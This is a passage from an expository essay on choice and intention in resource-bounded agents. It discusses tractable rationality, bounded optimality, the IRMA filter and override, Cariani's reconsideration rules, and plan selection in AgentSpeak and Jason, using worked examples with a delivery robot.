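If she considers each decision in isolation, she bets on the pair every time, because it is twice as likely to win. She then wins all 100 bets with probability 2/102 and otherwise wins nothing, so her expected value is √100 × 2/102, or about 0.20. If she instead bets on the single event every time, she wins exactly one bet with probability 100/102, for an expected value of about 0.98.

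A greedy rule does even better. It goes through the decisions in order and picks the best option given the choices already made, as if later decisions would add nothing. It bets on the pair in the first decision. In the second, betting on the pair again would add (√2 − 1) × 2/102, or about 0.83/102, while betting on event 2 would add 1/102. The rule therefore bets on event 2, and on the single event in every later decision. Its expected value is 101/102, the highest possible here.

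Camara proves this contrast, assuming that problems in NP stay hard even for a computer given limited help prepared in advance for each input length. For objectives like the square root of a total, the greedy rule always achieves at least half of the best possible expected value. For every rule that is both rational and tractable, the guaranteed fraction of the best value falls towards zero as n grows. With 10,000 decisions of the kind just described, the investor who considers each in isolation gets about 2% of the best value.

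A choice rule can violate rationality in Camara's sense and still follow an ordering. He interprets the greedy rule as following an ordering in which earlier decisions take absolute priority over later ones, so it violates only continuity. He also describes a rule that runs the greedy method alongside a rational and tractable one and takes whichever result is better by the agent's true objective. This combined rule never does worse than the rational one, does better on at least one menu, and still secures half of the best value. But it violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, which amounts to α and β together, so its choices are not rationalisable. The theorem does not show that every good approximation must violate this axiom.

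*High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara 2020), an earlier version of the work, mentions an argument by the economist Charles Manski that an agent's welfare can't depend on what she would choose from menus she never faces. If he is right, violations of α and β may be harmless. However, an agent that holds an intention all day may face several menus as roads close and reopen, and these violations can then make it drop intentions it had reason to keep.

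In *Tractable Choice*, a short account of the results, Camara answers the complaint that such theorems depend on the worst case. If a method solves 99% of menus in a minute but takes a year on the rest, an agent could stop it after a minute and settle for a worse choice in the remaining 1%. Camara accepts that this may be reasonable, but points out that the standard definition of rationality requires the best choice every time. He concludes that we need a more flexible definition of rationality, not of tractability.

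People seem to bracket their choices. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2020) ran experiments in which subjects invested under risk, divided money between people, or shopped with values set by the experimenters. Between 40% and 43% of subjects chose consistently with narrow bracketing, which treats each decision separately, and between 0% and 16% chose consistently with considering all their decisions together. After adjusting for how much each model rules out, narrow bracketing best described 74% of subjects. The results don't establish why people choose this way, so the limits of computation are only one possible explanation.

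### Deciding how long to deliberate

The robot's best approximation depends on what its time is worth. Suppose recharging makes the parcel late on only some shifts, and the robot has to do a calculation to find out whether today is one of them. If the probability of lateness is ½, recharging and delivering by the free road is worth 9 when the parcel is on time and 5 when it is late, for an average of 7. Going without a recharge is worth 6, so without the calculation the robot recharges and expects 7. With the calculation, it recharges and gets 9 if the parcel will be on time, and skips the recharge and gets 6 if it would be late, for an average of 7.5.

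The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's choice minus what the agent loses by computing. Here the improvement is 0.5, so the calculation is worthwhile if the robot loses less than that by stopping to calculate. If the probability of lateness were only 1/5, the improvement would be 0.2, and a robot that lost 0.3 by stopping would do better to use the additive ordering.

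But the robot also needs time to work out these figures. It could first ask whether working them out is worthwhile, but answering that question takes time too, and so on without end. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets a related exercise, in which an agent can turn left, turn right, or sit down to calculate which turn is better and then make it. If calculating reduces utility, either turning left or turning right generally has a higher expected utility than calculating first, because the agent could make the better turn immediately and avoid that loss. This result is little help to an agent that doesn't know which turn is better.

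Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian approached the problem differently in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They ask which program is best for a given machine, instead of which action is best for an agent at each moment. A program l is bounded optimal for machine M and a class of environments E if

V(l, M, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every program l′ that can run on M

where V is the expected utility of what the machine does when it runs the program. The world continues to change while the program runs, so slow thinking lowers V without any separate charge for time. Because exact bounded optimality is very difficult to prove, they also define an asymptotic version. It requires that the program, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, do at least as well as any other program does on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments.

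On this view, the right approximation is whatever the best program uses. If lateness is rare and calculation slow, that may be the additive ordering. The regress stops because the robot doesn't deliberate about how to deliberate. Its designer may have to, and finding the best program can be far harder than making any one of the robot's choices, but the designer can do this work once, in advance, for thousands of shifts. A program can also be bounded optimal without anyone having proved it, just as a choice can be implicitly rational, but the definition then doesn't help anyone find that program.

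In practice, designers often stop the regress early. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes artificial agents in which a separate process has the agent calculate more precisely when more is at stake. That process may misjudge the stakes, and no higher process checks its judgment.

### Stored values and exceptions

Pollock argues that an agent that cares about 150 yes-or-no features would have to store a ranking with 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. His count includes self-contradictory descriptions. Without them, there are still about 4 × 10⁷¹ partial descriptions to rank, far too many for any brain or computer.

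His alternative is to store a number for each simple feature, which takes about 300 entries, and to add the numbers unless there is a recorded exception. Someone may value a bowl of vanilla ice cream highly, but much less straight after a dill pickle, so the combination gets its own entry. This only works with cardinal values, because an agent that knows only how two features rank can't work out where their combination would rank.

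The robot needs four entries, as it did with weighted goals. The first three are still 5, 3 and 1, but the fourth is now a value of 4 for delivering and recharging together, instead of a deduction of 4. To evaluate w2, the robot uses this combined entry instead of the separate entries for delivering and recharging, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. If two exceptions overlap, the agent subtracts what it would otherwise count twice. Suppose delivering by the free road also earns a bonus, which gives this combination an entry of 7. Then w2 is worth 4 + 7 − 5 = 6, subtracting the 5 for delivery because both entries include it.

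The database also lets the agent use the additive ordering as a default. A combination may have no entry because the sum is correct or because the agent has no information about the combination. Pollock argues that it is reasonable to assume the sum is correct until there is evidence against it, because we normally expect causes to keep working the same way when other things are present. A new robot with only the first three entries intends to recharge. When it learns about lateness, it adds the fourth entry and from then on intends not to recharge.

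The simple entries can also be wrong. Pollock describes a traveller who sincerely says she likes foreign travel but has never enjoyed a trip. He thinks such human likings act as stored estimates of how satisfied a person will be with her situation, which she can correct when she notices how she actually feels. If so, the agent learns about its own full ordering, and may have only an approximate one at any given time.

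A compact store of values makes it easy to evaluate a world but doesn't find the best one. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, denies that agents outside toy problems should even look for it. If an agent can construct one plan for a goal, it can usually construct infinitely many, and there may be no best plan among them. He proposes that the agent combine all its adopted plans into a master plan M and make a change C exactly when

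EU(M after C) > EU(M)

where EU is expected utility. Satisficing also lets an agent act on a plan that may not be the best. The difference, as Pollock sees it, is that a satisficer remains content with the plan it has, whereas his agent accepts any plan that improves matters and replaces it when it finds a better one. This contrast is a little unfair to Simon, whose level of aspiration can rise.

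Reaching a better world may require removing some plans and adding others in a single change. Suppose lateness lowers a world's value by 6 instead of 4, and the robot has already adopted plans to recharge and to avoid the toll road, which lead to w5, worth 4. Adding a delivery would lead to w2, worth only 3, and dropping the recharge would lead to w7, worth 1. A robot that considers only one step at a time therefore keeps its current plans, even though dropping the recharge and adding the delivery together would lead to w1 and gain 2.

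The robot's intentions therefore depend on which changes it considers. Pollock rules out trying changes at random, since there are infinitely many, and gives only a preliminary sketch of how an agent should select them. In this sketch, the agent starts with a crude plan for one goal and looks for flaws in it, including conflicts with plans it has already adopted.

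## How earlier intentions narrow later choices

An agent's existing plans can also save it work. Once the delivery robot has decided to deliver the parcel, it no longer has to compare worlds in which the parcel stays on board. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) presents an agent design that uses plans to reduce reasoning in this way. Later writers call the design IRMA, for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture.

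### From a partial plan to a new intention

Like other BDI designs, IRMA includes a library of recipes for action. A recipe is only a belief about what would work, while a plan is a set of intentions the agent has adopted. Plans are usually partial. A lecturer may plan her morning and late afternoon and leave the hours between open. She may also decide to buy a book without deciding how to get to the shop or how to pay. Detailed plans for the distant future are rarely worth making, because too much may change.

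Five components turn partial plans into further intentions:

- The means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill in a plan. If the lecturer intends to read a certain book today, it proposes the library and the bookshop. It can run at any time, but it must run before the plan fails for lack of a necessary step.
- The opportunity analyser proposes options when the surroundings change. These options need not serve any existing intention, and some of them are ways to avoid a new threat.
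- The compatibility filter blocks options that do not fit the agent's plans and beliefs.
- The filter override can send a blocked option to deliberation anyway, along with the intention it conflicts with.
- Deliberation weighs the options that reach it and produces new intentions, which become part of the agent's plans.

The filter blocks more options when the agent has settled more of her plan. If the lecturer intends to pay for the book in cash, the filter blocks spending all her cash on lunch. If she has decided only to buy the book, the filter allows it, because she could still pay by card.

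Suppose the robot intends to deliver the parcel. The means-end reasoner proposes the free road and the toll road. The robot notices an idle charger, and the opportunity analyser proposes recharging. Recharging would make the parcel late but would not prevent the delivery, so the option passes the filter. After deliberating, the robot rejects recharging because it would lower the value of the robot's best world from 6 to 5. If another robot asks to borrow the cargo bay for the whole shift, the filter blocks the request, and the robot deliberates about it only if the override lets it through.

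The same components deal with failure. If the free road closes, the intention to deliver no longer has a means, and the means-end reasoner searches for another. If the delivery itself becomes impossible, there may be no larger plan to repair. The desire behind the delivery can still lead to a new intention if an opportunity arises later.

### Choosing from a reduced menu

We can describe the filter with the choice function C. Let I be the set of things the agent already intends, and let

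S_I = {x ∈ S : everything in I is true in x}.

The agent then accepts C(S_I) instead of C(S). The menu S is unchanged, but the agent compares only the worlds in S_I. If the robot has settled on delivering, S_I contains w1, w2, w3 and w4, half of the eight worlds in S, and the robot chooses w1.

If n yes-or-no facts can vary freely, settling k of them reduces the number of possible worlds from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. With twenty facts, settling ten leaves 1,024 of 1,048,576 worlds. Decisions reduce the number this much only if they are independent. For example, once the robot has decided to deliver, deciding to do at least one of delivering and recharging rules out nothing, because all four remaining worlds already fit that decision.

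This filter does no harm as long as the menu and the ranking stay the same. If the agent's intentions are true in all the best worlds on S, and its choice function satisfies α and β, then every chosen world passes the filter and C(S_I) = C(S). The agent can lose value when the menu or the ranking changes after it has formed its intentions. If the robot decided on the toll road before the free road reopened, the filter leaves w3 as its best option, a loss of 1.

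To predict what the robot will do, an observer must know its earlier intentions as well as its menu and ranking. With all eight worlds open, the robot chooses w1 if it has settled nothing and w3 if it has settled on the toll road. We could make the menu and ranking sufficient by giving the robot a new ordering that puts every world compatible with its intentions above every other world. Roy, in *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, considers a similar approach and rejects it because the agent would again be choosing from the whole menu. The new ordering gives the same choices, but the robot no longer saves effort by comparing fewer worlds, which was the reason for having a filter.

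Roy also extends the filter to uncertain results. His agent keeps an option only if it gives at least probability p of an intended outcome, and then chooses among the remaining options by preference. If p is 1, the agent considers only options that guarantee what it intends, and if p is 0, it considers every option. Suppose w1 is worth 10 and the free road is open with probability 0.7. The free road then has an expected utility of 7.3, compared with 5 for the other road. A robot that intends to deliver and sets p at 0.9 rules out the free road and takes the other one. If it sets p at 0.6, it keeps both options and takes the free road.

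Roy thinks this filter violates continuity, one of the axioms behind expected utility. Continuity requires that whenever one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as the middle one. His worry seems unnecessary, because if two gambles each give at least probability p of an intended outcome, so does any mixture of them, and the mixture is still an option.

Roy also models how intentions simplify choices by grouping options that differ only in detail. Once the robot intends to deliver, it can treat all the ways of delivering by the free road as one option and all the ways by the toll road as another. It then has to rank the groups, and Roy leaves open how it could do this with little computation while respecting its preferences.

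### Valuing a new option alongside existing plans

The agent must still assign a value to an option that passes the filter, and that value depends on what else the agent intends. Horty and Pollack (2001) argue in *Evaluating new options in the context of existing plans* that existing plans, even partial ones, can make a new option more or less desirable. For example, recharging is less desirable for the robot once it has settled on a delivery. The standard theory of rational choice, by contrast, evaluates options in isolation.

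An option can also become cheaper because it shares steps with an existing plan. A natural measure of its cost in context is

added cost = cost of the plans with the option − cost of the plans without it,

where the cost of a partial plan is the cost of the cheapest way to complete it. Suppose, for illustration, that a trip by the free road costs the robot 3 and a trip by the toll road costs 4. A shop on the toll road has a package to collect, which is worth 2 to the robot, and stopping there costs another 0.5.

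| Already settled | Cost without collection | Cost with collection | Added cost | Net value of collecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −2.5 |
| deliver, road undecided | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| deliver by toll road | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| deliver by free road | 3 | 7.5 | 4.5 | −2.5 |

The collection is worth adding to a delivery if the robot hasn't chosen a road, but it isn't worth a separate trip. A robot that has already chosen the free road would need a second trip, so it turns the collection down and ends up 0.5 worse off than if it had left the choice of road open. The table therefore supports leaving plans partial, even though each extra detail would have reduced the options to consider.

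The calculation also assumes that the robot will carry out its existing plans. If the customer cancels the delivery after the robot has agreed to the collection, the package again costs 4.5 to collect and is worth only 2. The robot needs to remember that it took on the collection because of the delivery, or it may still make the trip. In *There's More to Life Than Making Plans*, Pollack and Horty (1999) therefore treat assessing alternatives as one part of plan management, which also includes managing commitments and monitoring the surroundings.

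### Do intentions pay for themselves?

The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Deliberation uses up time, and while the agent deliberates the world may change.
2. Checking whether an option fits the agent's intentions costs less than weighing it.
3. The blocked options are seldom so much better that missing them outweighs the deliberation saved.
4. The agent can recognise most of the important exceptions cheaply.

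If all four conditions hold, an agent with limited resources does better on average by filtering its options. Whether they hold depends on the agent and its surroundings.

Suppose the robot loses 0.1 in value for each world it evaluates and 0.02 for each world it checks for a delivery. Evaluating all eight worlds loses 0.8. Checking all eight and evaluating only the four with a delivery loses 0.16 + 0.4 = 0.56, which saves 0.24. But if the delivery has become worthless since the robot settled on it, the best world with a delivery is worth only 1, while w5 is still worth 4, so the robot loses 3 by filtering. If this is the only risk, filtering is better on average when the probability of that happening is below 0.24 / 3, or 8%.

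Checking is cheap here because a world is a complete description. A proposed option usually isn't. To find out whether option o fits its intentions, the agent has to know whether at least one world on the menu contains them all:

S_I ∩ ‖o‖ ≠ ∅

Checking whether an option is compatible with earlier intentions is in general a satisfiability problem, so a perfect filter may be as slow as the deliberation it was meant to shorten. Bratman and colleagues suggest checking only some kinds of incompatibility, such as whether two actions overlap in time or space. A known method does this in polynomial time for an important class of cases. They also accept imperfect filters, which may be "leaky" (letting through some incompatible options) or "clogged" (blocking some compatible ones).

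The two faults have different consequences. Suppose the robot has 100 to spend and intends to make two purchases at 40 each. A leaky filter might compare a third purchase at 40 with each of the others separately and let it through, since any two cost only 80. If the robot notices during deliberation that all three cost 120, it has wasted only a little time. If it doesn't, it adopts a plan it cannot carry out. A clogged filter might reserve 60 for each purchase as a precaution and block even the second one, so the robot would lose a good option without considering it.

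The work saved by a smaller menu also depends on how the agent deliberates. An agent that evaluates worlds one by one does half the work when the menu is halved. An agent that finds the best world in one sweep through a conditional preference network saves only one step for each settled fact, so the filter may take more work than it saves.

Some intentions make deliberation harder, even though they leave fewer worlds to choose from. If the robot's errands do not interact, it can judge each one separately and run every errand worth doing. Once it intends to use no more than half its battery, it has to compare combinations of errands to find the best one within that limit, which is a knapsack problem. Intentions that fix single facts, such as delivering the parcel, are less likely to cause this problem.

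Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, accepts that a committed agent will miss some opportunities. He thinks that for limited agents, occasional careful deliberation is often better than repeated poor reasoning. He also argues that commitment saves no reasoning if the agent keeps an intention only as long as it is useful, all things considered. To apply that rule, the agent would have to work out what is best at every moment, and its intentions would then have no effect on its choices.

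Singh proposes giving each intention a level of commitment, ideally equal to the utility the agent expects from it. The agent reconsiders the intention when it has spent well over that much effort, or when it has run out of means that are easy and safe enough. A robot that expects a utility of 6 from a delivery could keep a running total of the effort it has spent on the trip and reconsider when the total goes well above 6. This takes almost no computation. But the total doesn't change when the free road reopens or the customer cancels, so tracking it alone would not make the robot reconsider in those cases.

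### Overriding the filter

The override in the 1988 design responds to news. It holds a list of conditions, and if a blocked option meets one of them, the agent weighs that option against the intention it conflicts with. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders and bold when it lets the block stand. Their example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. She is on her way to a broken display, carrying a replacement picture tube that she intends to fit.

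| What Rosie finds | Does she reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | yes | She turns it up and saves a tube, so caution pays |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | yes | She repairs it, but the gain is less than the cost of deliberating |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | yes | She replaces it as planned and has wasted time |
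| There is a spare tube, worse than hers | no | She loses nothing, so boldness pays |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing the two would be easy | no | She misses a worthwhile improvement |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing the two would disrupt important work | no | She fits the worse tube, and boldness still pays |

In the last case, Rosie does something worse than an alternative she knows about and would have chosen if she had thought about it. Bratman and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in her design, because deliberating and then switching would have been worse overall than carrying on.

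They also argue that no override can avoid every mistake. If Rosie reconsidered only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change, she could adopt the new option at once and skip the deliberation. With a less sensitive override, she wastes less time deliberating but misses more opportunities. If tubes are expensive, she should probably reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one, but when two tubes hardly differ, she should probably fit the one she brought.

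The override also has to take little effort, because it runs on options that the agent would otherwise ignore. Suppose deliberating about a blocked option takes 0.5 units of effort, testing one takes k, and the override sends one blocked option in five to deliberation. The average effort per blocked option is then k + 0.2 × 0.5 = k + 0.1, which is less than the effort of deliberating about every blocked option only if k is below 0.4. If the test involves working out how good the option is, k may be close to 0.5, and the override would then take more effort than deliberating about every blocked option.

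Bratman holds that when people don't reconsider an intention, they are usually relying on habit and haven't deliberated about whether to reconsider. He judges such cases by whether the habits are reasonable, given their consequences. He restricts this two-level test for people, but conjectures that an unrestricted version may suit the design of artificial planners. Like bounded optimality, the test applies to a general policy, so the agent needn't work out whether reconsidering is worthwhile each time.

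### Cariani's criticism of earlier rules

The 1988 paper does not specify which conditions the override should contain. Cariani (2024), in *Intention reconsideration in artificial agents*, tries to fill this gap with a rule that would work for any task. He separates reconsidering an intention, which is what the override deals with, from revising a plan. If someone has tickets for a Broadway musical and a favourite artist announces a concert in Washington, she first has to decide whether to reconsider going to the musical. She has to cancel the hotel in New York and sell the tickets only if she then chooses the concert.

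Cariani starts from a rule that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette used in 1990 in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes that appear as it moves. The agent reconsiders if

points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v,

where v is a number the designer chooses. The rule is cheap because the agent can see how many points each hole is worth. But suppose the agent wants to reach 100 points as soon as possible. It has 99 and is heading for a hole worth 5 when a hole worth 1 opens nearby. The nearby hole would get it to 100 sooner, but the rule ignores it because it scores less.

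A more general rule would compare overall desirability:

D(new option) − D(current intention) > τ

This rule favours the nearby hole, because D takes account of what the agent is trying to do. A minor difficulty is that the size of the difference depends on the scale of D, so the threshold τ has to be set for that scale. Cariani's main objection is that the rule takes too much effort to apply. Deliberation presumably compares desirability too, so the override would do nearly the same work as the deliberation it is supposed to prevent. The agent also cannot simply observe how desirable an option is overall, since this may depend on the value of the hole, the distances to it and to the tiles, and the agent's wider aims.

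The objection is convincing against an exact comparison but less so against an estimate. The robot could use its full ordering to deliberate and the additive ordering to decide when to deliberate. The estimate would sometimes be wrong, as every override sometimes is.

Another family of rules treats reconsideration as metareasoning, or reasoning about whether to reason. The agent compares the value of deliberating with the value of carrying on. In a version that Schut and colleagues built for Tileworld in 2004, the agent calculates two numbers:

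q₁ = steps to the hole it intends to fill
q₂ = average distance to a location on the grid / number of new holes since it last deliberated

The agent carries on if q₂ is greater than q₁ and otherwise deliberates. Suppose the intended hole is 4 steps away and the average distance is 10. After two new holes, q₂ is 5, so the agent carries on. After three, q₂ is about 3.3, so it deliberates.

Cariani doubts that these numbers are good estimates of desirability. They leave out how many points the holes are worth and how close the new ones are, and an agent with a different aim, such as reaching exactly 100 points, would need different numbers. He also doubts that the comparison counts as metareasoning. Comparing two features of the grid does not qualify if the term means the work of a special faculty that monitors thought. If the term instead covers any decision about whether to start or stop thinking,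 every override qualifies, and we learn nothing about how an override should work by calling it metareasoning.

This last criticism is more about the name than the rule, since counting new holes might be a good way to decide when to deliberate, whatever we call it. A true metareasoner, which calculated the value of deliberating, would avoid the criticism that its numbers are arbitrary, but would again face the objection about the computation it requires.

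### Reconsidering on one cheap dimension

Cariani's own rule uses the factors that make an option desirable, which he calls determinants. In Tileworld these include points and distance. A determinant is known if the agent can assess it reliably at little or no cost. The agent reconsiders if a new option is much better than its current intention on at least one known determinant dᵢ:

dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ

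Each determinant has its own threshold τᵢ. The agent compares the new option only with its settled answer to the same question, where a question is a set of options that exclude one another. Suppose the agent can fill a hole worth 2 that is 4 steps away or a hole worth 5 that is 6 steps away, and it settles on the hole worth 5. A hole worth 7 then appears. All three options are answers to the same question, which hole to fill, and the new one is worth 2 points more than the settled one. The agent therefore reconsiders if its threshold for points is below 2, though it may still choose the hole worth 5 after deliberating.

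The Tileworld rule from 1990 is the special case in which only points matter. The delivery robot can use the general rule if the free road reopens while the robot is on its way to w3. The new option, w1, is better by 1 because it avoids the toll road, and is otherwise the same. The robot reconsiders if its threshold for the toll road is 0.5, but if the threshold is 1.5, it drives on without comparing the two worlds any further.

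An agent need not use these determinants when it deliberates. Cariani suggests that the agent could build a rough model of its own utility function after the fact, much as some programs approximate a machine-learning system to explain its outputs. The override would use this rough model, while the agent would still deliberate with the utility function itself.

The rule meets his requirement that an override be cheap, but several kinds of case cause trouble for it.

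Interacting factors can lead the robot to make two kinds of mistake. The first is deliberating needlessly. If the robot has settled on w1 and finds an idle charger, recharging improves its position by 3 on one determinant. With a threshold below 3, it stops to deliberate and finds that w2 is worth less than w1. Failing to reconsider is more serious. Suppose the robot has settled on w2 and can't easily assess whether the parcel will be late. No known determinant then favours w1, so the robot never reconsiders, although w1 is better.

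An agent that checks each improvement against a separate threshold can pass over an option that is better in several small ways. Suppose the thresholds are 2 points and 3 steps, and a new hole is worth 2 more points and is 3 steps closer than the current one. Neither difference exceeds its threshold, so the agent keeps heading for the current hole, although it is worse in both respects.

**Unusual aims.** Cariani returns to an agent that has 99 points and wants exactly 100. It is heading for a hole worth 3 points, 10 steps away, when a hole worth 1 point opens 5 steps away. The new hole is worth less and may not be close enough to pass the distance threshold. Cariani replies that reaching 100 can itself be a determinant. This works here because the agent can check it by adding two numbers. But if designers can add a determinant whenever the rule gives a bad result, the rule predicts little,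 and each addition makes the override take more computation. Cariani's definitions even allow overall desirability to be the only determinant. If the agent could assess it with little computation, his rule would be the same as the desirability rule he rejects.

In another of Cariani's variants, the agent sees what a hole is worth only when it is within 5 steps, so the points of a very valuable hole 6 steps away do not trigger the override. Cariani accepts this because an agent that investigated every unknown value would lose the stability its intentions are meant to provide. That is reasonable if investigating takes a lot of effort, but if one extra step would reveal the value, the agent might do well to take it.

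The override can repeatedly trigger deliberation about an option the agent has already rejected. Suppose a hole worth 50 appears on the far side of the grid, and the agent deliberates and rejects it as too far away. At the next moment, the hole is still worth far more than the current one, so the override makes the agent deliberate again. The definition needs a record of rejected options, or the agent may spend its time rejecting the same one.

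**Questions the agent has not settled.** If a stranded robot asks for help, the delivery robot may not have settled whether to help, so Cariani's rule has nothing to compare the request with. He says that such an option should stay blocked and that new questions should arise through ordinary deliberation as they become relevant. But in his formal model, the only other options that reach deliberation are those that secure a precondition of something the agent already intends. Helping the stranded robot does not do this, so the delivery robot never considers it. The 1988 design has an opportunity analyser to propose such options. If helping would prevent the delivery, a suitable condition in that design's override could still send the option to deliberation.

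## Choice in working agent programs, and the experiments on reconsideration

Programmers who build BDI agents usually write plans rather than a filter or an override. They use a language such as AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao designed in 1996 to capture the main features of the Procedural Reasoning System. An interpreter then runs the plans and must make three choices in every cycle.

### One cycle of AgentSpeak

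Here are two AgentSpeak plans for the delivery robot, each with its triggering event, condition and body:

```
+!deliver : free_road_open <- !drive(free_road); hand_over.
+!deliver : toll_road_open <- !drive(toll_road); hand_over.
```

The event `+!deliver` occurs when the robot acquires the goal of delivering the parcel. The condition after the colon must follow from the robot's beliefs, and the body after the arrow lists actions and subgoals. An exclamation mark indicates a goal. One cycle runs as follows:

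1. The robot updates its beliefs. Changes in belief and new goals join a list of events.
2. The event selection function picks one event, in this case `+!deliver`.
3. The interpreter finds the plans with that trigger and keeps those whose conditions hold, called the applicable plans. If both roads are open, both plans are applicable.
4. The option selection function picks one applicable plan.
5. The chosen plan starts a new intention or, if it serves a subgoal, goes on top of the intention that needed it. An intention is therefore a stack of partly completed plans.
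6. The intention selection function picks one intention, and the robot carries out one step of it.

Agent platforms usually choose by simple default rules. In Jason, an interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak, the agent handles the oldest event first and gives each intention one step in turn (round robin). Lecture notes from the University of Liverpool describe the default for choosing a plan as first in, first out, so the programmer sets priorities by the order she writes the plans in. Jadex is another BDI platform. According to *Chapter 8. Plans* of its guide, each plan has a numerical priority, which is 0 unless the programmer changes it. Jadex chooses among plans of equal priority in order of appearance, or at random if the programmer prefers.

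Both defaults for choosing a plan amount to an ordering of plans. The robot takes the free road if it is open and the toll road otherwise. These choices lead to w1 or w3, the same worlds the desirability ordering would select. They also satisfy α and β, because the robot always takes the first applicable plan on a fixed list.

But this ordering covers only the plans for one event. Suppose a low battery creates a second event, `+!recharge`, which has its own plan. No step in the cycle compares delivering with recharging, so the robot adopts both intentions. At best it ends up in w2, worth 5, instead of w1, worth 6. Under round robin it may do worse, driving one step towards the customer and the next towards the charger.

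The programmer can prevent this by making the recharging plan applicable only when there is no parcel to deliver. The robot then chooses well, but the programmer has done the ranking, and the program contains only her conclusion. In Doyle's terms, the robot's choice is implicitly rational. If a situation arises that she did not foresee, such as a customer not minding a late parcel, the robot has no utilities it can use to work out a new choice.

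Programmers can replace Jason's selection functions with their own Java code, so the robot could in principle pick the plan that leads to the most desirable world. However, a plan with unfilled subgoals could lead to any of several worlds. The result also depends on the robot's other intentions, which is why Horty and Pollack evaluate options in the context of existing plans.

### Choosing again after a failure

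Suppose the robot takes the free road and finds it blocked. Some platforms store all applicable plans when they make the first choice and try the next one after a failure. This is quick, but the robot would try the toll road even if it had closed in the meantime.

Jason instead creates a failure event, `-!deliver`. If the programmer has written a plan for this event that sets the delivery goal again, the interpreter uses the robot's current beliefs to look for applicable plans. Jason therefore chooses from the plans that apply after the failure, whereas the first method chooses from the original set minus the failed plan.

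The current menu may still contain the plan that failed. If the robot still believes that the free road is open, it will choose it again. To prevent this, the programmer has to record the failure in the robot's beliefs or write a selection function that checks for it. A failure plan can also repair the situation before the robot tries again. For example, a robot half a mile up a blocked road may be unable to use any of its original plans until it drives back to the junction.

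If no failure plan covers the goal or any of the larger goals it serves, Jason drops the whole intention and prints a warning. How long the robot persists after a setback therefore depends on what the programmer has written.

Good news affects the robot less. If the free road reopens while the robot is on the toll road, this creates an event, but the robot stays on the toll road unless it has a plan for that event. The interpreter checks a plan's condition when it selects the plan and does not compare the plan with its alternatives afterwards. In this respect, an ordinary AgentSpeak program behaves more like Rao and Georgeff's single-minded agent than an agent that keeps consulting a ranking of worlds.

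### Reordering goals between steps

A program can also keep its goals in an explicit list and change their order as it runs. Fisher's *Agent Deliberation in an Executable Temporal Framework* describes agents written as rules of temporal logic, the logic of statements about time. A goal has the form ◇p, meaning that p will be true at some future moment. The interpreter tries to make the rules true by building a course of events one state at a time. For each new state, it goes down the list of outstanding goals and achieves each one that is compatible with the rules and the goals it has already included.

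Before each step, a priority function can reorder the list, using the history of the run so far:

new list = priority_function(old list, history).

In one example, an agent wants to be famous, sleep, eat lunch and make lunch, in that order. A first reordering puts lunch ahead of sleep because it matters more at the moment. A second is based on which plans are available. The agent has no plan for becoming famous, so that goal goes to the end. Making lunch goes to the front because the agent can't eat lunch until it has made it.

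Fisher's method ranks possible states, though only one step ahead. It goes down a list of goals and includes every goal that fits, which is the same as choosing by ranked goals with one goal at each rank. But the list can change at every step, so the whole run may not follow a single ordering.

Fisher compares priority functions using a simple planetary rover that cannot explore minerals and water at the same time. Its sensors report both at first, then only minerals, then only water. The table below shows what the rover explores at each step under two strategies.

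| Strategy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest goal first | minerals | water | minerals | water | minerals | water |
| Minerals always first | minerals | minerals | minerals | minerals | water | – |

The second strategy finishes sooner because one visit to the water satisfies all the outstanding goals of exploring it. But if the sensors reported minerals at every step, the rover would never explore the water.

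Fisher therefore defines a fair strategy as one that, from some point on, continually attempts any goal that stays outstanding forever. With a fair strategy, the interpreter constructs a course of events that satisfies the rules if and only if such a course exists. Taking the oldest goal first is fair, but always putting minerals first is not.

Fairness is awkward to represent with a choice function, which gives the same result whenever the options are the same. The rover has the same two options at steps 1 and 2, but under the first strategy it chooses minerals and then water. We can describe this by treating the options as tied and using age to break the tie, or by including the rover's history in the worlds it chooses among.

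A simpler version of the method lets the programmer state preferences between pairs of goals. These preferences may form a circle, for example with fame above making lunch, making lunch above eating it, and eating it above fame. No ordering of the goals can then satisfy all three preferences, and an earlier implementation relied on the programmer to avoid such circles.

### Searching for a good order of steps

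An agent with several intentions may fail because it carries out their steps in the wrong order. Yao and Logan, in *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents*, give the example of a Mars rover with two tasks. To study a rock, it collects a sample and then analyses it, and the analysis overwrites the data buffer. To send an image, it compresses the image in the buffer and then transmits it, and transmitting requires turning away from the rock. If the rover finishes either task before starting the other, it can no longer do the second.

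There are six ways to interleave the two pairs of steps. Four of them achieve both goals, because the rover collects the sample before transmitting and compresses the image before analysing. The other two, which finish one task before starting the other, fail. Taking intentions in order of arrival therefore always fails to achieve one of the goals here, while round robin happens to achieve both.

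Yao and Logan's scheduler, called SA, looks for a good order by simulation. At each cycle it builds a tree of possible next steps and repeats four operations:

1. It picks a promising leaf of the tree, which represents some sequence of steps.
2. It adds the steps the agent could take next.
3. From one of these new leaves, it runs several simulations with randomly chosen steps, continuing each until the agent has achieved all its goals or can do nothing more.
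4. It keeps the best simulated result and uses it to update the estimates of the steps that led there.

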